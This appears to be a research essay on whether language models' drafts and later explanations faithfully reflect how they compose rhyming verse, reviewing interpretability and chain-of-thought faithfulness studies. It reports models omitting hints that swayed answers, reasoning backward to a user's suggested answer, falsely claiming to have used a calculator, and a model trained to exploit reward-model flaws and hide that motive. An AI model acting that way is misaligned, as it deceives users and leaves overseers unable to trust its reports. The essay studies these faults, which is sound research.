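GPT-5 wrote the requests and judged the poems, and it may have already seen some of the human-written ones. It gave no separate score for form. Cai and colleagues print only one request, for free verse about a child's memory of a father leaving. In its reasoning, the trained model lists aims, such as focusing on sensory details, then writes the poem without trying out or rejecting any lines. On number puzzles, by contrast, a model trained with the same method learned to try one solution after another and discard those that failed.

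Choosing among several drafts did not help the trained 7B model beat more human poems, and its win rate stayed at 25.0%. In mathematics, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and its own critic picked the best in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.5% to 68.4%. The model's writing had improved, but its critic still couldn't pick out its better poems reliably enough to raise the win rate.

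### Distraction or too much attention to form

Reasoning could harm a poem by distracting the model from the request, or by focusing it on the rules that are easiest to count. There is more direct evidence for distraction. Models pay less attention to the constraints after reasoning, and they often overlook a simple rule after planning their content carefully. Qu and colleagues suspected something similar when models wrote out the rules of a Chinese tune pattern and then broke them. But the attention measurements come from two very small models, and longer reasoning does not do more damage, as it should if extra text alone were the cause.

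The evidence that reasoning makes models pay too much attention to form is weaker. Reasoning helps models meet countable requirements, but neither *When Thinking Fails* nor *POEMetric* found that it did so at the expense of meaning. IFEval could not have detected such a tradeoff, because a program that counts commas and words doesn't measure whether a text makes sense.

Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina's program accepted Greek poems with good rhymes and broken sentences, which are the clearest examples of form being achieved at the expense of meaning. A model that revises until its poem passes a checker will tend to leave faults that the checker doesn't test for, whether or not the model reasons in writing.

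A researcher could separate the two explanations by having one model write the same metrical poems with thinking on and off. A program would check the form, and readers who didn't know which mode produced each poem would judge whether it made sense. If the model is distracted, it should break more of the simple instructions after thinking. If it focuses too much on form, its rhymes and syllable counts should improve while its sentences get worse.

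## Whether a model's account of how it wrote matches what happened inside

If a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it wrote the carrot couplet, it could reply that it chose "rabbit" first and built the line around it, or that it wrote word by word and found the rhyme at the end. Either reply would sound plausible, regardless of which was true.

A draft in thinking mode also serves as an account of how the model composed the poem. Unlike a later explanation, it comes early enough to affect the poem.

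Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, want a model's account to be grounded as well as faithful. A grounded account arises from the process it describes. If a model always gives the account "I chose the rhyme first", that account is faithful whenever the model did choose the rhyme first, but it isn't grounded, because the model would have given it however it wrote the line.

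### Changing the draft to see whether the poem changes

The direct way to test whether a draft shaped a poem is to alter the draft and let the model continue from there. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models on other tasks. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The table applies similar changes to a draft of the carrot couplet.

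| Change to the draft | If the draft shapes the poem | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the chosen rhyme from "rabbit" to "habit", before any trial line | The line ends on "habit" | The line still ends on "rabbit" |
| Cut everything after the list of rhymes | The line changes or gets worse | The model writes much the same line |
| Record a nine-syllable trial line as having ten | The model keeps the short line | The model writes a ten-syllable line anyway |

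The swap also gives a number. If a researcher has the model finish each version of the draft many times, the effect of the draft on the ending is

$$E = P(\text{habit} \mid \text{draft picks habit}) - P(\text{habit} \mid \text{draft picks rabbit})$$

If the poem ends on "habit" 90% of the time after the first draft and 5% after the second, $E$ is 0.85 and the draft largely determines the ending. If $E$ is close to zero, something else determines it, perhaps a silent plan that formed while the model read the first line.

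Paraphrasing the draft tests whether the poem depends on the draft's content, in which case the poem should survive the rewording. If it doesn't, the draft's exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see, which Young notes is possible in principle.

Deleting part of a draft gives a result that is harder to interpret than replacing it. If the model writes the same line after its syllable count is deleted, the count wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it when it was there. Either edit also leaves text that the model would not have written, so the model may detect the oddity and correct it.

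Drafts are most likely to matter where the model fails without them. In the test by Yue and colleagues, Qwen3 14B rarely produced two rhyming Chinese syllables with thinking off, so most of its successes with thinking on probably depended on the reasoning text. It often produced a single rhyming syllable with thinking off, so a draft for an easy rhyme may describe a choice the model would have made anyway.

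### Influences that a draft leaves out

Researchers usually can't observe a model's reasoning directly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they look for inconsistent behavior instead, such as steps that contradict the final answer or an answer that changes because of a hint in the prompt.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, according to Young. When a hint influenced a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains leveled off.

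Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. When the hint had changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures also depend on the classification method.

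Young counted keywords and found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and doesn't need to repeat everything in the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer gets a less complete account than one who reads the reasoning.

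A request for a poem often contains hints too. If a user writes "maybe end on 'rabbit'", the model might list three rhymes, weigh them and pick "rabbit" without mentioning the suggestion. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, gives some reason to expect this. It tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A suggested rhyme is a helpful hint, but the finding may not apply to poems, which have no single right answer, and nobody seems to have measured how often models acknowledge suggested rhymes.

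### Reasoning toward an answer it already has

A hint can also determine the steps of a model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found this when they examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations while it was calculating 5 times cos(23423). The model can't compute that cosine directly, and the user had told it that he got 4 when he worked the problem out by hand.

Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. In the attribution graph, features for the suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined into "4 divided by 5", which gave 0.8. Suppressing these features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

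For the square root of 0.64, by comparison, the model did compute the square root of 64, and it reached 8 whatever answer the user suggested. When it had to find cos(23423) without a suggestion, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one. The graph also couldn't show why the model attended to the user's suggested answer when there was one.

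Working backward from the answer is a fault in arithmetic, but poets do it routinely. A poet who wants to end on "rabbit" has to find words that lead there, and Claude did this silently in the carrot couplet. An account of this process is unfaithful only if it reverses the order. For example, a draft might read "he is hungry, hungry animals eat carrots, rabbits eat carrots, so I'll end on 'rabbit'". If "rabbit" was already active before the model wrote any of this, the model may have picked the word first and then written an argument that led to it.

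### Lines and reasons in a draft

Unlike most reasoning about a multiple-choice question, a draft of a poem contains pieces of the answer. If the line "And ate the whole of it like a rabbit" appears in both the draft and the poem, the model very probably copied it. A researcher can test this by changing "whole" to "half" in the draft and checking whether "half" appears in the poem.

A stated motive has no such visible connection to the result, since "I want a playful tone" could come before almost any couplet about a carrot. To test whether the motive affected the poem, a researcher would replace it with another, such as "I want a solemn tone", and leave the chosen rhyme and any trial lines unchanged. If the poem stays the same, the motive had no effect on it.

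The final answer can differ even from the model's last written draft, as it often did in DeepSeek-R1's drawings. A reader can find such a mismatch by comparing the two texts, but can't tell from the text alone that a motive the model gives is false.

The draft also doesn't show how the model arrived at its first words. If the list of rhymes opens with "rabbit", one or more forward passes produced that word, and the text doesn't record the computation inside them. A model can therefore write a draft that fully determines the poem and still be wrong about why it chose the rhyme.

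### Explanations after the fact

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 is the clearest case of a later explanation that doesn't match the process. One internal path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses what is in effect a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is partly right, since one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying. They also drew a graph for the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the request for an explanation hadn't made the model switch to the school method.

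They think the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. It learned to add through training that adjusted its weights to produce correct answers, and nothing required its method to match the textbook one. The same could easily happen with verse. People have written a great deal about how they compose poems, so a model can reproduce a poet's description of searching for a rhyme whether or not it did anything similar.

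Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured how often models' later explanations of their answers leave out a known cause. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. On 2,116 questions, this sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

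These rates are far below the 40% to 90% that Young found for reasoning written before the answer. The two studies used different models, questions and hints, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, it fits the idea that a reader can learn more from a draft than from a later explanation.

An explanation that never mentions the expert could still depend internally on what the expert said. Eftekharizadeh looked for such a dependence in the activations and concludes that the study leaves the question open. Several results at first seemed to show one. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted almost perfectly which answer the expert had named, and changing the activations along it altered what the model was about to say in its explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had nothing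 to do with what the expert had said. The fourth model passed one of the tests, though the real and control changes differed in size.

### Whether a model has anything to look back at

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its own output never reports how that output was produced. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model predicts the explanation token by token, as it did the answer. A true explanation would have to draw on the activations, weights or training data behind the answer. If the model has no access to these, Sarkar says, its explanation cannot reflect them. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are meant to explain, and he recommends that chatbots tell users this when asked for an explanation.

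The argument depends on its "if" condition, which doesn't fully hold in a transformer. The vector at the newline after "grab it" depends only on the text up to that point, so it is still the same when the user asks about the couplet later in the same conversation. The model can still attend to that vector and the information it contains about "rabbit" and "habit", but this doesn't establish that the model uses that information when it explains itself.

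The model would presumably form a similar vector if the user had typed the whole couplet and the model had only read it. A vector that looks like the memory of a plan could therefore also be a prediction of the user's next line. A model could describe the vector's contents correctly and still be wrong in saying that it wrote the couplet.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models can report part of their own processing. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a vector disposes a model to say. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how small changes to the vector $h_\ell$ at one token affect the final layer at that token and all later ones, and they average the result over a thousand prompts to get a table $J_\ell$. Applied to a single vector, it gives

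$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning a final vector into a score for every token. The highest scores form a short list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

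The paper argues that the representations found this way form a small set that the model can put into words, hold in mind on request and reason with. Most of the model's processing happens outside this set. According to Anthropic's summary, a model that can't use the set still converses normally and writes grammatically, but loses its more complex reasoning.

If this picture is right, a model might be able to report some parts of its composing but not others. A planned word such as "rabbit" is the sort of concept the lens picks up, while matching sounds and tracking a line's length seem closer to the automatic processing that the model can't report. This is a conjecture, since the paper's introductory examples concern faces, computer code, proteins and suspicious search results rather than verse. A natural next step would be to apply the lens to the newline of a couplet. Even then, finding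 "rabbit" there would show only that the model was disposed to say the word, which it was about to do anyway, and not that it could say when it had settled on it.

### Training a model to describe its own processing

A model may describe itself badly because it never learned how. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training models on the results of interpretability experiments. They kept one model fixed as the target and trained a copy of it, or a different model, to answer questions about the target.

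In the activation patching task, the target model processed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. In a second task, the target received a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what would happen without the hint. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

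| Explainer | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, almost none of the model's statements about itself were correct, although some of the failures may have come from unfamiliarity with the expected answer format. With training, it predicted its own behavior better than Llama did from the same examples, an advantage Li and colleagues call privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the idea among the field's core hypotheses.

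A model may be no better than a close relative at explaining its own features. In a third task, explainers had to describe what activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, while the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's vectors, and 74.1 when the researchers first aligned the two models' activations. Similar activations seem to matter more than being the same model. Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a study of models' judgments about language, which Atkinson and colleagues cite as a reason for caution.

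The copy's task may also be easier than the word "explain" suggests. To predict how Qwen3-8B will answer without a hint, a copy of Qwen3-8B can partly work through the question in its own layers and use the result. This is useful, and a Llama model can't do it as well, but it is more like trying the problem again than recalling how the first attempt went.

In the patching and feature-description tasks, the researchers also give the explainer the relevant vector, but a model explaining its own couplet has to find that vector itself. The same method could still work for verse. A researcher could steer couplets at the newline thousands of times, record the endings, and train a copy of the model to predict them. The copy would learn how its activations affect a rhyme, and the researcher could then test whether it also explained its unsteered couplets more accurately.

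### Accurate descriptions that nobody trained

Atkinson and colleagues found that self-description can become accurate without any training for it. They taught Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, had to choose between washing machines that differed in five respects, such as noise and price. Each character had a hidden set of weights $p_1$ to $p_5$, and valued an object $x$ at

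$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $x_i$ is the object's value on attribute $i$ and the fraction rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The training examples showed only which object the character preferred. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't guess them from common sense.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute and compared its reports with the weights implied by its choices. After 1,000 steps of training, the 32B model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its choices and the intended weights, but its reports were still inaccurate, with a correlation of only 0.25 between them and its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

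The researchers then scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to reporting on them, and compared the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports, against 0.08 in 32 matched models with inaccurate reports. Both tasks relied most on the same layer in the models with accurate reports, while in the others the choices relied most on a layer 11 steps further up. This suggests that the accurate reports were grounded, since they drew on some of the same stored preferences as the choices. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the researchers can't use this method to tell whether any single model's report is grounded.

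The smaller 4B and 8B models learned to choose well, but their reports were negatively related to their choices, which the researchers can't explain. The 14B model also couldn't report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suspect that a preference has to be in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it.

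Something similar could limit reports about rhyme, because a plan that forms in a late layer leaves few layers after it to put the plan into words later. In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme reaches the newline token about halfway through the layers, which may or may not be early enough for the model to report it.

The two tasks also differ in kind, because Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines is a lasting disposition stored in the weights and available in any conversation, while a plan to end a line on "rabbit" exists only in the activations of one conversation. A model could therefore be good at describing its general habits and poor at describing what it did in a particular line.

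### "I chose the rhyme first"

According to the interpretability results, an accurate account of how a model wrote its couplets would be different for each model. The table gives these accounts for models that answer without drafting. The last column contains constructed examples, not text the models wrote.

| Model | What the experiments suggest | An account that would be faithful |
|---|---|---|
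| Claude 3.5 Haiku, carrot couplet | Candidate words at the newline influence both the ending and the words before it | "I had 'rabbit' and 'habit' ready before I began the line" |
| Qwen3 14B | The line begins with little planning, and the model fetches the rhyme sound near its end | "I wrote most of the line, then looked back for the sound" |
| Gemma 2 2B | Changes at the newline don't affect the rhyme | "I settled the rhyme when I got to it" |

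If Claude said "I chose the rhyme first" about the carrot couplet, the claim would be true, provided "chose" can mean having a few candidate words and favoring one. It would also be true of some of Claude's other poems, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of those they examined. Whether it holds for the rest is unknown. For Qwen3 14B, the claim would be mostly false, judging by the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen describe. For Gemma 2 2B, it would be false if Jacopin is right that the small models he tested commit to a rhyme only as they write it. All three models could produce the claim equally easily, because their training text includes poets making it.

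Thinking mode changes how a model writes a line, and therefore which account of the writing is true. If Qwen3 14B lists rhymes for "grab it", picks "rabbit" and then writes the line, anyone can read the draft and confirm that it chose the rhyme first. Its later explanation can be faithful because it rereads the draft, which it can't do if the draft is no longer in the conversation when the user asks.

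Because the same sentence can be true by luck, counting true accounts would not show whether a model knows how it wrote. If Claude planned exactly half of its poems and always claimed to have planned, it would be right half the time without knowing anything. A better measure is how much the claim depends on the fact:

$$D = P(\text{claims a plan} \mid \text{planned}) - P(\text{claims a plan} \mid \text{did not plan})$$

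$D$ is 0 for a model that always makes the claim, however often the claim is right, and 1 for a model that makes it only when it is true.

### A test on verse

A brief search found no study that asked a model how it had written a verse and then checked the reply against its activations. The nearest case concerns why a model added a verse rather than how it composed one. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about themselves. When asked for a one-line poem, the model added a rhyme about the task around 85% of the time.

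Features for these supposed flaws helped cause the extra verse. Suppressing them cut the probability that the model would begin one from about 48% to 12%. But training had also penalized the model for mentioning the flaws, so it didn't reveal its motive when asked. The example shows that researchers can trace a decision about verse to a cause that the model won't disclose. It provides little evidence about ordinary models, which haven't been trained to hide how they rhyme.

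A three-step test of composing could use Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public and whose rhymes respond to changes at the newline.

1. The model writes several hundred couplets in non-thinking mode. For each one, the researcher patches the newline with activations from a couplet on another rhyme and has the model rewrite the second line. If the ending and the words before it change to suit the new rhyme, the couplet counts as planned.
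2. In the original conversation, the researcher asks when the model settled on its rhyme. The options come in random order, and the wording favors none of them.
3. The researcher calculates $D$, and also has a different model answer the same question from the text alone.

The test includes a second model because a finished couplet can give clues about whether it was planned. Any good reader might guess that a line ending in "like a starving rabbit" was planned. If this outside model scores as well as the model that wrote the couplets, the writer has shown skill at reading poems but no special access to itself. The margin of error depends on the number of couplets. With 100 planned and 100 unplanned couplets, and claims of planning in 60% and 40% of them respectively, the difference $D$ would be 0.2, with a margin of error of about 0.14.

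A positive result would still not show whether the model based its account on its internal plan. Testing this requires changing the plan while keeping the text the same. The researcher would show the model its finished couplet, replace the activations at the newline with those from another rhyme, and ask which sound it had been aiming for. If the reply shifted toward the other rhyme, the activations must have influenced it, because the text had not changed.

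Eftekharizadeh's results show why the test needs a control. Almost any disturbance can change what a model says, so the researcher should repeat the swap with a vector built in the same way from couplets with scrambled rhyme labels:

$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(\text{real swap}) - \Delta(\text{scrambled swap})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift in the model's reply toward the other rhyme. The two swaps must also change the activations by similar amounts, which the researcher has to measure.

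The swap could also affect the reply directly, because activations that favor "-ight" may make the model more likely to write "night" in answer to anything. To rule this out, the researcher would ask the model something unrelated under the same swap, such as to name any sound. If "-ight" appeared just as often in those answers, the model would be repeating a sound it had been pushed toward rather than reporting a plan.

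If the reply didn't change, that would be evidence that the model doesn't access its plan through the newline, but it could still have access another way. It could use the last word of the first line, which also carries the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, or a form of the plan that the swap misses. It would help to run the same test on Qwen3 14B, making the swap at the rhyme word because the newline has little effect in that family. A model that rarely plans should rarely claim to, so if Qwen3 14B said "I chose the rhyme first" as often as Gemma 3 27B did, imitation would be the more likely source of the claim in both models.
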